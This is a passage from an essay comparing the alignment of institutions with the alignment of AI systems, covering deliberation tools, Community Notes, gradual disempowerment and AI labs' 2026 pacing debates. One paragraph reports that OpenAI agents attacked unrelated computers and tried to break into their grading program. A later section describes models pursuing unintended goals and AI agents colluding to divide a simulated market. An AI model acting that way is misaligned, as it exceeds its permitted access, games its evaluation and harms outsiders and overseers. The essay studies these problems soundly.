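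Separation works badly when one community's choice affects another, as with a polluted river, or when some members, such as children, cannot leave. Leibo and colleagues recognise that groups often try to bind outsiders. Environmental campaigners want laws that apply to every factory, and a religious baker may refuse to make a cake for a same-sex wedding. Leibo and colleagues propose letting communities set their norms within "broader societal constraints". Somebody has to set those constraints for everyone, and people with different values will disagree about what they should be.

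### Disagreement that people only imagine

Some apparent conflicts over values are mainly mistaken beliefs about what other people value. In 2024, Peter Andre, Teodora Boneva, Felix Chopra and Armin Falk published a survey of nearly 130,000 people in 125 countries. About 69 percent said they would give 1 percent of their household income every month to fight global warming, but respondents guessed, on average, that 43 percent of their fellow citizens would do the same. People guessed too low in every country. The survey also found that 89 percent thought their government should do more.

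The error matters because, as the experiments in Zurich suggested, many people will contribute to a common project only if they expect others to. People in the survey who thought others were willing to give were also more willing themselves, although this may be partly because generous people expect others to be generous. If low expectations do discourage giving, publishing the true figure would help, and this part of the problem is technical in the wide sense.

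Saying yes to a survey is easy, so people would probably contribute less than they say. People who want action may also disagree about what it should be. In 2016, voters in Washington State rejected a carbon tax by 59 percent to 41. Many opponents disliked the tax itself, but some environmental and labour groups that wanted strong climate policy also refused to support it. The proposal would have returned the revenue through tax cuts, while these groups wanted the state to spend it on clean energy and on the communities that pollution had harmed most.

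## Whether better tools for finding agreement shrink the disagreement

Washington's voters could only vote yes or no on the carbon tax, and institutions often record people's wishes this crudely. Some researchers think this causes much apparent conflict over values, and that people would turn out to agree more if institutions had better ways of finding out what they care about. If so, part of the disagreement is technical in the wide sense.

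### From "meaningful connection" to quarterly revenue

*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) is the most ambitious version of this argument. Its "stack" consists of the levels between a person and the institutions meant to serve them. In the main example, someone joins a social network because she wants meaningful connection. The recommendation software records this as engagement, such as clicks. The company reports it as daily active users, and investors see quarterly revenue, from which nobody can tell whether she has made friends or just can't stop scrolling.

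Edelman and colleagues give three reasons for such failures:

- Incentives at one level distort the values that reach the next. This is the familiar problem of bad proxies.
- Shared goals become hard to express. Once politicians press schools for higher test scores, parents and voters compare schools by their scores, and the debate is about how to raise them. Many of these people may want schools to produce creative, well-rounded adults, but nobody proposes it.
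- People cannot renegotiate the rules quickly enough, because elections and regulation take years and technology changes much faster.

*Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) contains a good example of the delay. In the early 2000s, Americans raised concerns about the rule for allocating donated kidneys, which took account of patients' time on the waiting list and the years of life they could expect to gain. A 20-year process with many rounds of public consultation led to a new formula with ten factors, which doctors and patient groups praised.

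Bad proxies and slow procedures can do harm even when everyone agrees on the goal. Difficulty expressing shared goals matters more for disagreement, because people may already agree and have no way to find out.

### What a ranking leaves out

Edelman and colleagues direct much of their criticism at preference rankings, which economists and many AI developers use to represent what people want. Suppose two people spend an evening scrolling instead of phoning a friend. One enjoys it and the other is hooked, but their behaviour implies the same ranking. A ranking also leaves out people's reasons. One group may rank free speech first because it helps people find the truth, while another ranks limits on harmful speech first because they protect dignity and safety. Each group could answer the other's reasons and might change its mind, but the rankings show only that they disagree. Some economists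 exclude choices made because of addiction or poor information. Edelman and colleagues reply that somebody then has to decide what counts as addiction, and that a ranking cannot settle this.

Edelman and colleagues also criticise values written as plain text, such as company mission statements and the principles developers use to train AI systems. Suppose a developer tells a system to be helpful, and a student asks it for the answers to a take-home exam. The system could help him pass by giving the answers or help him learn by refusing, and the instruction fits both. Values written as plain text can also be slogans. "Family values" may express a view about child welfare, or it may only show which political side someone is on. They make an exception for law, because courts have precedents and procedures for interpreting it.

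Their case against rankings is stronger in some settings than in others. They list kidney exchange and school choice as examples of the preference approach, and both work quite well with bare rankings. Parents who rank schools usually know what they are choosing, and the people who run the system do not profit by changing parents' minds. Rankings are much less reliable when a company can profit by shaping the choices it then treats as evidence of what people want.

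As a replacement, Edelman and colleagues propose "thick models of value", structured descriptions that limit what can count as a value without specifying which values people should hold. They compare these models to a grammar, which restricts how people form sentences but not what they say. A model might count something as a value only if people regard it as part of living well, which would exclude mere means such as getting rich. It might require a norm to come from a community's real practices, or a value to hold up from many points of view, as honesty tends to. It might also require a new value to improve on an old one. For example, if honesty and tact conflict, respect for the listener may explain when each should come first.

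The proposal is at an early stage. Edelman and colleagues describe thick models as "still mostly theoretical" and say that few implementations exist.

Even a perfect description of users' values might not change the social network. Its managers may know that many users regret the time they spend scrolling, just as DuPont's executives knew about the water, and keep the design because it is profitable. Edelman and colleagues therefore suggest intermediaries that would use AI to bargain for thousands of users at once, and would pay companies according to how much the users' lives improved by the users' own standards. This would change the company's incentives as well as its information. But it would need a measure of how well people's lives were going, which companies would have a strong reason to game, and Edelman and colleagues leave the design of that measure open.

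### Interviewing people about their values

The main working example of a thick model is Moral Graph Elicitation, which Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) describe in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* They define values as criteria that people use in making choices and care about for more than practical reasons. Someone choosing a restaurant for a reunion with an old friend needs one that is open, but only her wish for somewhere intimate counts as a value. They tested the method on 500 Americans, a sample representative by age, sex and political affiliation:

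1. Each participant chose one of three questions that a user might put to ChatGPT. A Christian girl who was considering an abortion asked what to do, a parent asked how to make a ten-year-old do his homework, and a third user asked what weapons the rioters of 6 January 2021 had used.
2. A chatbot running on GPT-4, a model from 2023, asked the participant what ChatGPT should consider in its answer. If the participant replied with a slogan, the chatbot asked what they would pay attention to in such a situation, or about a time when they had faced a similar choice.
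3. The chatbot summarised the answers on a "values card", which the participant could edit.
4. GPT-4 wrote short stories about people who moved from one value to another, and participants said whether the person in each story had become wiser.
5. If a majority said yes, the researchers drew an arrow from the old value to the new one. The values and arrows together make up the moral graph.

Klingefjord and colleagues used PageRank, Google's method for ranking web pages, to find the leading values. An arrow counts more if it comes from a value that many other arrows point to.

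About 97 percent of participants produced a values card, and the process typically took 15 minutes. The graph had 85 values and 100 arrows. About 89 percent of participants felt well represented, and a similar share thought their own value was in a fair position. Those who had started with slogans felt just as well represented as the others. The method also seemed to give weight to experience. Among participants who said they had had or considered an abortion, the most common value was "informed autonomy". As more people took part, that value rose in the PageRank results but slipped slightly in a simple vote count.

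The graph contained only one small circle of the kind Condorcet described, but circles had little chance to appear because the 100 arrows cover fewer than 3 percent of the 3,570 possible pairs of 85 values. GPT-4 also chose which values to compare and which one the story would present as wiser. In about 4 percent of cases, the researchers found a conflict they could not resolve and left it out of the graph.

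The stories are a more serious weakness. Klingefjord and colleagues prompted GPT-4 to make each change look like a plausible gain in wisdom, and they acknowledge that a convincing story might sway participants.

The interview may also change the values it is meant to record. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) describes an experiment with 200 American adults, where those who discussed other people's dilemmas with a language model temporarily gave more priority to personal values. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) followed up on how participants judged eight immoral acts about two weeks after they talked to a chatbot. Neither study used the moral-graph interviewer, whose effect could be smaller. But Edelman and colleagues warn that it is hard to separate what users would have said on their own from suggestions they merely accepted, and their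 own example is open to the same doubt.

### The Habermas Machine

The Habermas Machine starts from people's opinions and does not look for the values behind them. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, named it after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people would reach agreement if they deliberated under ideal conditions. The machine acts as a go-between, and participants never talk to each other. A round goes as follows:

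1. About five people each write a short opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. A language model drafts a large number of possible group statements.
3. A second model predicts how each person would rank the drafts, and a ranked-choice voting rule combines the predictions to select the best.
4. Participants rank the selected statements themselves and write criticisms of the winner.
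5. The machine uses the criticisms to write revised statements, and participants vote again.

The experiments involved 5,734 people in the United Kingdom. To compare the machine with human mediators, Tessler and colleagues formed 75 groups of six, trained one randomly chosen member of each group to write group statements, and offered that member a generous bonus for each statement the group preferred to the machine's. Participants chose the machine's statement 56 percent of the time. Its statements were longer, averaging 126 words to the mediators' 105, but participants endorsed them more strongly even after the researchers adjusted for length. In other experiments, participants preferred the revised statement to the first one between 64 and 68 percent of the time, so their criticisms evidently helped.

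The machine beat amateur mediators by a modest 56 to 44. More importantly, people's own positions moved. Tessler and colleagues measured a group's agreement by subtracting the smaller side's share from the larger side's, so an 80 to 20 split scored 60. Agreement rose after groups used the machine, but not after members simply exchanged opinions. The machine gave minorities more than their proportional weight when it revised a statement, but support for the majority position still grew, so some of the agreement came from people in the minority changing their minds.

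These shifts may not last, since participants gave their positions immediately before and after sessions of roughly an hour. The effect also seems to depend on the tool. *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse* (Argyle, Bail and colleagues, 2023) tested an assistant that suggested better wording to one person in a divisive online conversation. The other person reported a better conversation, and both became more willing to let opponents express their views, but neither changed their position on the policy.

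Arrow's theorem applies to the machine's voting rule as it does to any other, but the machine can help by adding options. In the valley, it might draft a plan that all three groups rank above everything the council had thought of, though better wording can't produce such a plan if none exists.

Later work has dealt mostly with scale. Tessler and colleagues warned in 2026 that in large groups, maximising approval might lead to short, bland statements. They suggest dividing 1,000 residents among 100 tables of ten, looking for common ground at each table, and then combining the results in two further rounds. Nobody knows how well this would work in practice. Participants also still have to read, write and come back as the discussion develops, so *Habermolt* (2026) lets them delegate this work to AI representatives. This saves time, but a person who has not read the arguments may not accept what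 her representative agreed to.

Some critics object to the aim of finding agreement. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) recounts Volpe's argument that maximising consensus may conflict with people's freedom to reason together, and that Habermas himself did not think deliberation should be organised to produce consensus. *Computation and Deliberation*, published in Communications of the ACM, argues that AI should strengthen the human relationships involved in deliberation. Tessler and colleagues concede that deliberating without meeting may fail to build trust, but they think privacy may also help people say what they believe.

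### Agreement across opposing camps

On Polis, an older online platform that doesn't need a language model, people submit short statements and vote on each other's. Software then groups people who vote alike and highlights statements that are popular in every group. This approach, called bridging, favours statements supported by people who usually disagree, rather than those with the most votes.

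Community Notes, the fact-checking system on the social network X, is a much larger application of the same idea. Users write notes to add context to posts, and other users rate how helpful the notes are. *Two Fault Lines* (2026) gives the formula that predicts the rating of note n by user u:

predicted rating = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ × fₙ

- μ is the general level of ratings.
- iᵤ is how generous the user's ratings tend to be.
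- iₙ is how helpful people find the note after the other terms are taken into account.
- fᵤ and fₙ are the positions of the user and the note on a scale that the software infers from past ratings. Their product is positive when the user and the note lean the same way.

The last term covers the support a note gets from people who share its leaning. X leaves this support out and publishes notes with a high iₙ. As a simplified example, suppose μ is 0.5, 90 raters have a position of +1 and 10 a position of −1, and all are equally generous. A helpful rating counts as 1 and an unhelpful one as 0.

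| Note | Helpful, according to the 90 | Helpful, according to the ten | Helpful, according to all 100 | fₙ | iₙ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 20% | 92% | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| B | 80% | 80% | 80% | 0 | 0.3 |

Note A has more votes, but note B has the higher iₙ because its support does not depend on which camp does most of the rating.

X publishes its code, so outsiders can check the results. *Request a Note* (2025) reproduced the system's decisions with 99.7 percent accuracy. On 28 February 2022, Twitter, as X was then called, replaced simple majority rule with bridging and told contributors about the change. *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026) reports less polarisation in ratings from the seven months after the change than in those from the eight months before it. People may therefore rate differently when they know that one camp's support is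 not enough. But Russia had invaded Ukraine four days before the change, so the subjects of the notes probably changed around then too.

The method's weak point is its single scale, which X uses to avoid reading too much into limited data. *Two Fault Lines* questions whether one scale can describe how contributors divide. If they divide in two ways, a note can appeal to both sides of one division and still have support from only one side of the other. *Auditing the Auditors* (2026) tested a two-stage alternative on ratings from 2023 and 2024. The alternative's median error in predicting the following week's ratings was 28 percent lower than the standard method's.

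Requiring broad agreement also means most notes never appear. The Digital Democracy Institute of the Americas found in 2025 that more than 90 percent of proposed notes remained unpublished. Meta still began testing a similar system in the United States that year, initially with X's algorithm.

Community Notes mostly deals with facts. Two users can agree that a post misstates the crime rate and still disagree about how long prison sentences should be.

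### Who decides what counts as a value?

Thick models are supposed to go further and capture values themselves, but they can do so only by ruling out some answers. Klingefjord and colleagues classify "follow the word of the religious leader" as a rule, not a value. One criterion they offer instead is whether ChatGPT can help the girl find people with more wisdom and life experience. Many believers might accept this as part of what they meant. Others would say that they care about obeying God, and that the interview had replaced this with something else.

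The statement "Abortion is murder" raises the same difficulty. Klingefjord and colleagues treat it as an ideological slogan and ask the person who says it about choices they have made in their life. But it may be a considered belief about killing, and someone who holds it has good reason to think it matters more than how a chatbot talks. Two people could agree on how ChatGPT should speak to the girl and still vote on opposite sides of an abortion referendum.

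The Meaning Alignment Institute's *Introducing Full-Stack Alignment* says that thick models are not neutral about values, because they take a stand on how values are structured. The institute replies that a structure leaves people free to hold different values, as a grammar leaves them free to say different things. Klingefjord and colleagues can also point out that nearly all their participants recognised themselves in the result, which is a fair reply for most of the Americans they interviewed. But they acknowledge that the process might work less well in countries with very different cultures, such as Nigeria or China.

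Another objection is that values become less useful as more people can accept them. Moats and Ganguly (2025), in *Bringing AI participation down to scale*, suggest that Republicans and Democrats might both accept that the wisdom of elders is important, but doubt that this would help an AI system with everyday tasks. Klingefjord and colleagues make a similar complaint about Polis, which had produced principles such as choosing the response with "the most good qualities". Their own cards are more specific, since each lists several things to pay attention to.

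Most of the favourable evidence on these tools comes from people who built them. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman also co-wrote *Full-Stack Alignment*, as did Tessler and Bakker, who worked on the Habermas Machine.

### From a statement to a decision

The tests show that these tools can reduce some kinds of disagreement. The Habermas Machine brought small groups closer together on policy questions, at least for a short time. Moral Graph Elicitation found considerations that people with opposing slogans could endorse, and Community Notes finds corrections that opposing camps accept. But participants did not have to give up anything to agree. All three groups in the valley might endorse a statement that the town should protect its landscape and create jobs, and the council would still have to decide whether to build the resort.

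Citizens' assemblies that worked without AI provide some evidence about what happens after a group reaches agreement. In 2004, 146 of the 153 members who voted in an assembly in British Columbia recommended a new electoral system. About 58 percent of voters supported it in a referendum the next year, just short of the required 60, and only 39 percent did in a second referendum in 2009. An Irish assembly recommended liberalising the country's strict abortion law in 2017, and 66 percent of voters chose to repeal the constitutional ban the following year. A third of voters were still opposed, but the assembly had helped to find a proposal that a majority would accept, which is often all a legislature needs.

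Someone with authority also has to adopt the result. Klingefjord and colleagues developed their method with support from Democratic Inputs to AI, a programme in which OpenAI gave ten teams $100,000 each to design ways for the public to influence its models. Moats and Ganguly report that the exercises were not binding, and that one critic, Marci Harris, compared them to "market research". Many of the teams they interviewed got the impression that OpenAI was not very interested in the final results, although they praised the freedom the company gave them. OpenAI had said from the start that this was a pilot.

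People who would lose from a result have the least reason to adopt it. Klingefjord and colleagues concede that their method cannot settle questions that are fundamentally about who wins and who loses, and for these they suggest voting or separate AI models for different groups. The Meaning Alignment Institute is more hopeful, describing conflicts, including the war between Russia and Ukraine, as searches for a deal that fail because people consider too narrow a range of offers. Some negotiations probably do fail for this reason, as China's farm reform suggests, but a wider range of offers does not solve a commitment problem. Edelman and colleagues think AI negotiators could build trust by committing to shared values, but do not yet know how to stop a negotiator from falsely claiming to have principles.

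vTaiwan, a Taiwanese project that brings together citizens, officials and companies, has used Polis on questions where somebody stood to lose. Its representatives told a workshop that they use the statements to start face-to-face negotiations, according to Moats and Ganguly. In 2015 it consulted the public on Uber, whose drivers were competing with licensed taxis. People for and against the company found points they could agree on, such as insurance for passengers, and the government drew on the discussion when it wrote new rules for taxis that use apps. Uber did not immediately comply. It suspended its service in February 2017 after Taiwan sharply raised the fines for unlicensed transport, and came back two months later in partnership with licensed car-rental companies.

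## Whether institutions are harder to align than AI systems

Engineers who build AI systems also have an alignment problem, which is to make a system pursue the goals people want. Many of their difficulties also arise in schools and companies, such as rewarding a measurable proxy and getting the proxy without the goal. Writers on AI alignment have long disagreed about whether governments and companies pose the same kind of problem as machines, and about which problem is harder to solve. If institutions are like machines with badly chosen goals, better engineering ought to fix them, and the design view is largely right.

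### Reshaping the parts

Some of these writers think institutions are harder to align because of what they consist of. A modern AI system is a network of billions of numbers, which its developers train by repeatedly adjusting the numbers to reduce its errors on examples. They can read every number, copy the system, and run a thousand copies through the same test with one word changed.

Nobody can inspect and modify a ministry the way developers can an AI system, because its behaviour depends on what its staff are thinking, which outsiders cannot read and have no right to rewrite. Reformers also can't make two copies of a ministry to compare two rules. The trials with Brazilian mayors and American cities are probably the nearest equivalent, and researchers needed years to find out what happened to changes as small as a letter. Powerful institutions also already exist and can resist reform,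 whereas nobody has yet built the most powerful AI systems.

But developers can read every number in an AI system and still not know why it did something. In the summer of 2026, a group of software agents built by OpenAI attacked computers unrelated to their task and tried to break into the program grading them, even though OpenAI had access to their inner workings. *Who gets to set AI's speed?* in The New Indian Express takes these details from an investigation by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems.

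People are also easier to reshape than the argument assumes. Economists usually take an agent's goals as fixed and look for incentives, while AI developers try to build in the right goals. Korinek and Balwit (2022) argue in *Aligned with Whom?* that the two approaches are more similar than they appear. A manager who offers a bonus is working around the parts of an employee that she cannot change, much as a programmer works around old software. But parents, religions and military leaders try to change what people want, and often succeed. AI developers can shape goals more easily, probably much more easily, but the difference is one of degree.

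### Keeping the values that people already have

Other writers think institutions should be easier to align. An AI engineer has to work out what human values are and put them into a system that starts with none. The members of an organisation already have human values, so on this view its designer only has to make sure the organisation preserves them, not define them.

The argument is right that human institutions have an advantage over AI systems in common sense. Korinek and Balwit imagine a man getting ready for a party who tells his phone to "call Jon", meaning his brother, whom he has listed as Jonathan. The phone wakes his boss at 11 p.m. instead. A human assistant would have known he meant his brother. Institutions rely on this kind of understanding all the time. A hospital manager told to shorten a waiting list does not need a rule against letting the patients die, and legislators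 can require "reasonable care" and leave judges to decide what it means. But this advantage is shrinking, because current language models would probably handle the phone call correctly.

The weak point is the word "preserve", which makes combining people's values sound like the easy step. Each resident of the town with the valley had a consistent ranking, but the majority's preferences were circular. Although no resident's values were lost, the town had no ranking to preserve until it chose a procedure for producing one. Decent people in a prisoner's dilemma can also produce a result that none of them wants. DuPont's executives presumably had ordinary human values, since they took some care of their own workers, but the company still polluted its neighbours' water.

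Leaders with excellent values would not solve this either. Korinek and Balwit consider a perfect altruist who runs an AI system for everyone's benefit. If he is wrong about what people want, or they change their minds, he becomes a dictator, and the risk is greatest where no democratic process can correct him. An altruist who runs a ministry poses the same risk.

An engineer also has to combine people's values when an AI system serves more than one person, and no training method determines how much weight each person should get. The difficulty of combining values therefore doesn't show that institutions are harder to align than AI systems, though it removes most of the reason for thinking that institutions are easier.

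### The Federal Reserve

It is fairer to compare an institution with an imagined AI system that has the same powers than with today's chatbots, which have far less power. For example, Congress has told the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, to aim for maximum employment and stable prices. The Fed can put millions of people out of work by changing interest rates, yet it mostly pursues these goals and stays within the law. If a company built an AI system that ran monetary policy as dependably, many researchers would think the company had come close to solving the alignment problem.

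The Federal Reserve does make serious mistakes. It aims for inflation of about 2 percent, but it kept interest rates near zero until March 2022, and consumer prices rose 9.1 percent in the year to June 2022. It raised rates above 5 percent by mid-2023, and inflation fell. This looks more like a bad forecast by people trying to do their job than a persistent gap between the institution's conduct and its purpose.

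However, the Federal Reserve is a favourable case, because monthly figures for prices and employment let everyone see whether it is failing. A police force or a school would be a much less favourable one. Congress also did not say how much unemployment the country should accept to bring inflation down, a difficult question of values on which savers and borrowers may disagree. The AI system in the comparison is imaginary, so nobody can check how badly it would behave.

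### Speed and repair

An institution can't act much faster than the people in it, so its overseers usually have time to notice and correct a badly stated goal. The English government tightened its waiting-time target over about eight years and could have changed course at any step. An AI system might carry out a badly stated goal before anyone had learned much from watching it. Fast-growing companies sometimes also act on a badly stated goal before their founders can correct it, but this happens over months or years.

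The slowness of institutions also delays repairs. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, complains that political institutions move slowly. According to Amodei, AI models went from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies in four years. Reforming the American rule for allocating kidneys took 20 years.

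Engineers can also discard a bad model and train another, whereas a hospital has to keep treating patients while its managers reform it, so every intermediate stage has to work. Founders can sometimes choose the rules before an institution exists, as the delegates who drafted the United States Constitution did in 1787, but even they had to win over states whose leaders owned slaves and meant to keep them. An unfinished AI system has no staff or beneficiaries to defend it against redesign, although its owner may resist changing it. It also becomes hard to replace once thousands of businesses depend on it.

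Intelligence alone would not remove all the obstacles to aligning institutions. Some writers conclude that engineers should concentrate on aligning AI, because systems much cleverer than people would soon solve the coordination problems that defeat people now. Such systems would certainly help where know-how is missing, and they might invent better ways to check whether someone is keeping a promise. But Myerson and Satterthwaite's result holds even when traders are perfectly rational, and a ruler with a brilliant adviser can still break his word. A cleverer adviser also would not find a fact that settles how the town should weigh its walkers against its job seekers.

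### The operator's goals and everyone else's

Part of the dispute arises because people are comparing different tasks. Korinek and Balwit say that an AI system has direct alignment if it pursues the goals of the person or company that runs it, regardless of how it affects anyone else. It has social alignment if it pursues goals consistent with those of society, taking into account everyone it affects. The two differ because of externalities, which are harms or benefits to people who never agreed to them.

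In one of their examples, Mark runs a social network and builds software to recommend whatever keeps users engaged. The software also makes politics more polarised. If Mark is dismayed, direct alignment has failed, because he gave the software too narrow a goal. If he finds out and does not change course, the software is doing what he wants, and only social alignment has failed. The harm is the same in both cases, but the remedies differ. A better engineer could help Mark if he is dismayed, but if he is indifferent, it would take a law, a tax or angry customers to change his behaviour. In 1984 DuPont was in roughly the same position as the indifferent Mark.

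People who think AI systems are easier to align than institutions often compare the direct alignment of AI with the social alignment of institutions, when they should compare the same kind of alignment in both. Getting a machine to obey its operator (direct alignment) may well be easier than getting a company to obey its owners, or it may be harder. But getting either to serve everyone it affects (social alignment) is largely the same problem, and mostly a problem of government.

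Korinek and Balwit accept that Arrow's theorem rules out a complete social ranking in general, so they settle for a partial one. People may agree that option A is better than both B and C but disagree about B and C. They call a system socially aligned if it never goes against the comparisons people agree on. Since hardly anything has unanimous support, they suggest that near-universal agreement could be enough.

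This standard can drop only so far before it allows contradictory instructions. In the valley, two thirds of the residents supported each step of the circle, so a two-thirds standard would be too low. Nobody with a consistent ranking can support every step of a circle. In a circle of n options, each person can therefore support at most n − 1 of the n steps, so at least one step has the support of no more than a share of 1 − 1/n. This limit is two thirds for three options and 95 percent for 20, so a 95 percent standard cannot produce a circle with fewer than 20 options.

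Such a high standard leaves out most of the questions people argue about. Korinek and Balwit accept that where people disagree, society may let operators choose or may have to settle the conflict through politics. We can use their definition to condemn a system that poisons a river, but not to decide what the town should build.

### What institutions need people for

AI can make some institutions easier to check. Bias was hard to prove when individual loan officers decided who could borrow, whereas an auditor can test a lending algorithm on thousands of cases. But an institution that replaces its loan officers with an algorithm also loses people who might have objected to a bad rule.

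*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that this loss could be enormous. In its account, people keep institutions in line explicitly, by voting, striking or boycotting, and implicitly, because institutions need human work and thought. In the United States, consumer spending is about 70 percent of the economy, and about 60 percent of national income goes to workers. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Their need for educated workers gave them a reason to build schools, and they have to worry that soldiers might refuse to fire on a crowd.

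The argument runs as follows:

1. Companies replace workers with AI systems because the systems are cheaper or better, and companies that refuse lose business to those that don't.
2. Less income goes to workers, so companies have less reason to make what ordinary people want.
3. Governments get more of their revenue from AI and less from workers, so they have less reason to educate citizens or listen to them. Automated police and soldiers do not refuse orders.
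4. Companies use their growing wealth to influence laws and public opinion, which makes the process harder to stop.

This could happen even if every AI system did exactly what its operator asked, so solving direct alignment would not prevent it. Trying to fix one institution can also weaken another. If the government supported everyone out of the profits of AI, people would have an income, but they would depend on a government that no longer depended on them. Acemoglu's model of the ruler implies a similar problem. The ruler keeps his promise because the citizens can stop producing what he wants to tax, and that threat is weak if machines produce nearly all of it.

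Kulveit and colleagues' main historical evidence comes from "rentier states", which live on income from oil or similar sources and so can ignore their citizens. Political scientists disagree about how much oil wealth weakens democracy. Michael Ross found in 2001 that oil wealth tends to go with less democracy, but Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over long periods and in 2011 reported no general effect of this kind. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one. Dependence on citizens may therefore matter more while institutions are forming than later. But even an oil state needs human soldiers and officials, so none of these countries shows what would happen without them.

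An institution can also need people and still treat them badly, as the colonists on Providence Island did when they enslaved the workers they needed. Being needed protects people only if they can refuse to provide what the institution needs. Pensioners do little paid work and no military service, but politicians in many democracies court them because they vote. So explicit control, such as voting, can protect people whose labour nobody needs, at least while most other people still work.

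*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, points out that they also assume technological progress continues without interruption while people lose influence. This assumption is open to doubt, because people who are losing influence still have some and could use it to slow the process. Kulveit and colleagues had already argued that competitive pressure would push companies and governments to continue. How well people can resist that pressure depends partly on coordination, and AI companies provided some evidence on this in 2026.

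### The pace of AI development in 2026

An AI company that slows down alone may lose customers and investors to its rivals, so all of them may race even if all would prefer a slower pace. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped a promise to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate. Under its new policy, it would pause only if it also had a significant lead over its competitors. In September, Amodei warned of a commercial "race to the bottom" in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) and called on the industry to slow down. He proposed independent evaluators inside every leading company, an exemption from competition law so that companies could agree on limits, and eventually an agreement with China.

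The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the essay within days. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump and Chinese state media rejected it. Even willing governments would have trouble checking each other, because a data centre training a more powerful model looks the same from outside as one answering everyday questions. The New Indian Express points out that the 1963 test-ban treaty left out underground explosions because nobody could reliably detect them from a distance.

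But some companies slowed down without waiting for the others. In August OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*. On 30 November Anthropic announced a delay of at least six weeks to the main training of its next model. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* quotes Amodei as saying no particular incident had prompted the delay. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* notes that Anthropic was also keeping some newer models from general release until its misuse filters improved.

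In a pure prisoner's dilemma, no company would have done any of this. The distinction between direct and social alignment suggests why they did. A model that ignores its limits is a danger to its maker and a poor product, so the maker has its own reasons to restrain it, and the remaining obstacle is the technical problem of making it reliable. But a company loses more than it gains by slowing down further for the sake of outsiders. Anthropic has said that it will wait 14 days before using a new model to help build a more capable one, but Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days for the whole industry. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) attributes the difference to pressure from competitors and investors. Amodei says that only a law can secure general compliance, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026).

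The removal test does not identify one main cause. If engineers knew how to make every new model safe, companies and countries would have much less reason to slow down. If promises were enforceable, those that wanted to slow down could do so together. Trump's refusal is a different obstacle, since he does not accept that a slower pace would be better.

Critics also doubt that the companies' restraint is worth much. Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic can verify the delay, because only the company knew the original date. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) asks whether the industry should be allowed to police itself and notes that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive proposed to slow it. Anthropic and OpenAI have both promised to give independent evaluators the same kind of access that employees have. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier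 Essay*, the blogger thezvi welcomes the promise but reports that the evaluators have so far received less access than this, partly because the companies have trade secrets to protect.

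## What research each diagnosis recommends

Each obstacle to slowing AI development in 2026 requires different research, and someone who misidentifies the obstacle may spend years on work that would not help even if it succeeded. For example, better engineering could make models more reliable, but it would not persuade a president who does not want to slow development.

Economists and political scientists have studied faulty design, failed coordination, power without commitment and plural values for decades. Some newer research programmes come from AI researchers, who expect large numbers of AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) to trade and work with one another. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) proposed a field that would study how people and machines can make each other better off. *Institutional AI* (Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues,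 2026) proposes governing AI agents with public rules and penalties. The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield studies how people come to punish the same conduct. In *What Humanity Needs To Flourish In The Next Decade*, Weyl, Evans and White ask how human institutions should change to cope with AI, a project they call "reverse alignment".

| Diagnosis | Central question | Methods | Existing programme | Measure of success | Result that would count against it |
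|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty design | Which rules would produce the result people already agree on? | Models, simulations, trials of rival rules | Institutional AI | The result improves and stays improved once people have adapted to the rules | Officials know a better rule and could easily adopt it, but do not |
| Failed coordination | How can people who would all gain from a change make it together? | Game theory, laboratory groups, field studies | Cooperative AI; Hadfield's work on normative institutions | People keep to an agreement even when strangers join | Everyone knows that the others are ready to change, and nobody does |
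| Power without commitment | What would make a promise to the losers believable? | History, bargaining experiments, studies of courts and legislatures | Parts of reverse alignment | A group accepts a reform it used to block, and receives what it was promised | The group still refuses when a binding promise would more than cover its losses |
| Plural values | How can people with different aims live under common rules? | Voting theory, surveys, trials of deliberation | Parts of reverse alignment; Full-Stack Alignment | People who lose a decision still regard it as fair | Informed people with nothing at stake rank the options alike |

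The last column guards against the fault that critics find in the idea of transaction costs, which can explain any failure after the event.

### Rules for firms that collude

On the design view, researchers should look for better rules and test them against the old ones. Pierucci and colleagues argue that AI developers cannot rely on training and written instructions alone. A capable model may have picked up goals that nobody intended and may ignore instructions that conflict with them. Several models may also settle into a harmful arrangement even if each behaves well by itself. Pierucci and colleagues would therefore change the incentives, whatever goals the agents have.

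A companion paper with the same main title, *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026), tested the idea in a simulated market. Two AI agents each ran a firm that could make two products. In each round the firms decided how much to make, and prices fell as output rose. The set-up follows a 2024 study by Lin and colleagues, in which the firms could not talk to each other but still divided the market, each concentrating on the product it could make more cheaply.

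In that study, the price of a product was 100 minus half the total quantity for sale, and a firm paid either 40 or 50 to make each unit. The table shows what each firm gains by leaving one product entirely to its rival.

| Outcome | Quantity of each product | Price | Profit per firm each round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both firms make both products and compete | 73.3 | 63.3 | 1,444 |
| Each firm makes only its cheaper product | 60 | 70 | 1,800 |

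Each firm gains about 356 a round, and customers pay more for less. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues reason that even a purely selfish firm will stop if

p × S ≥ Δπ

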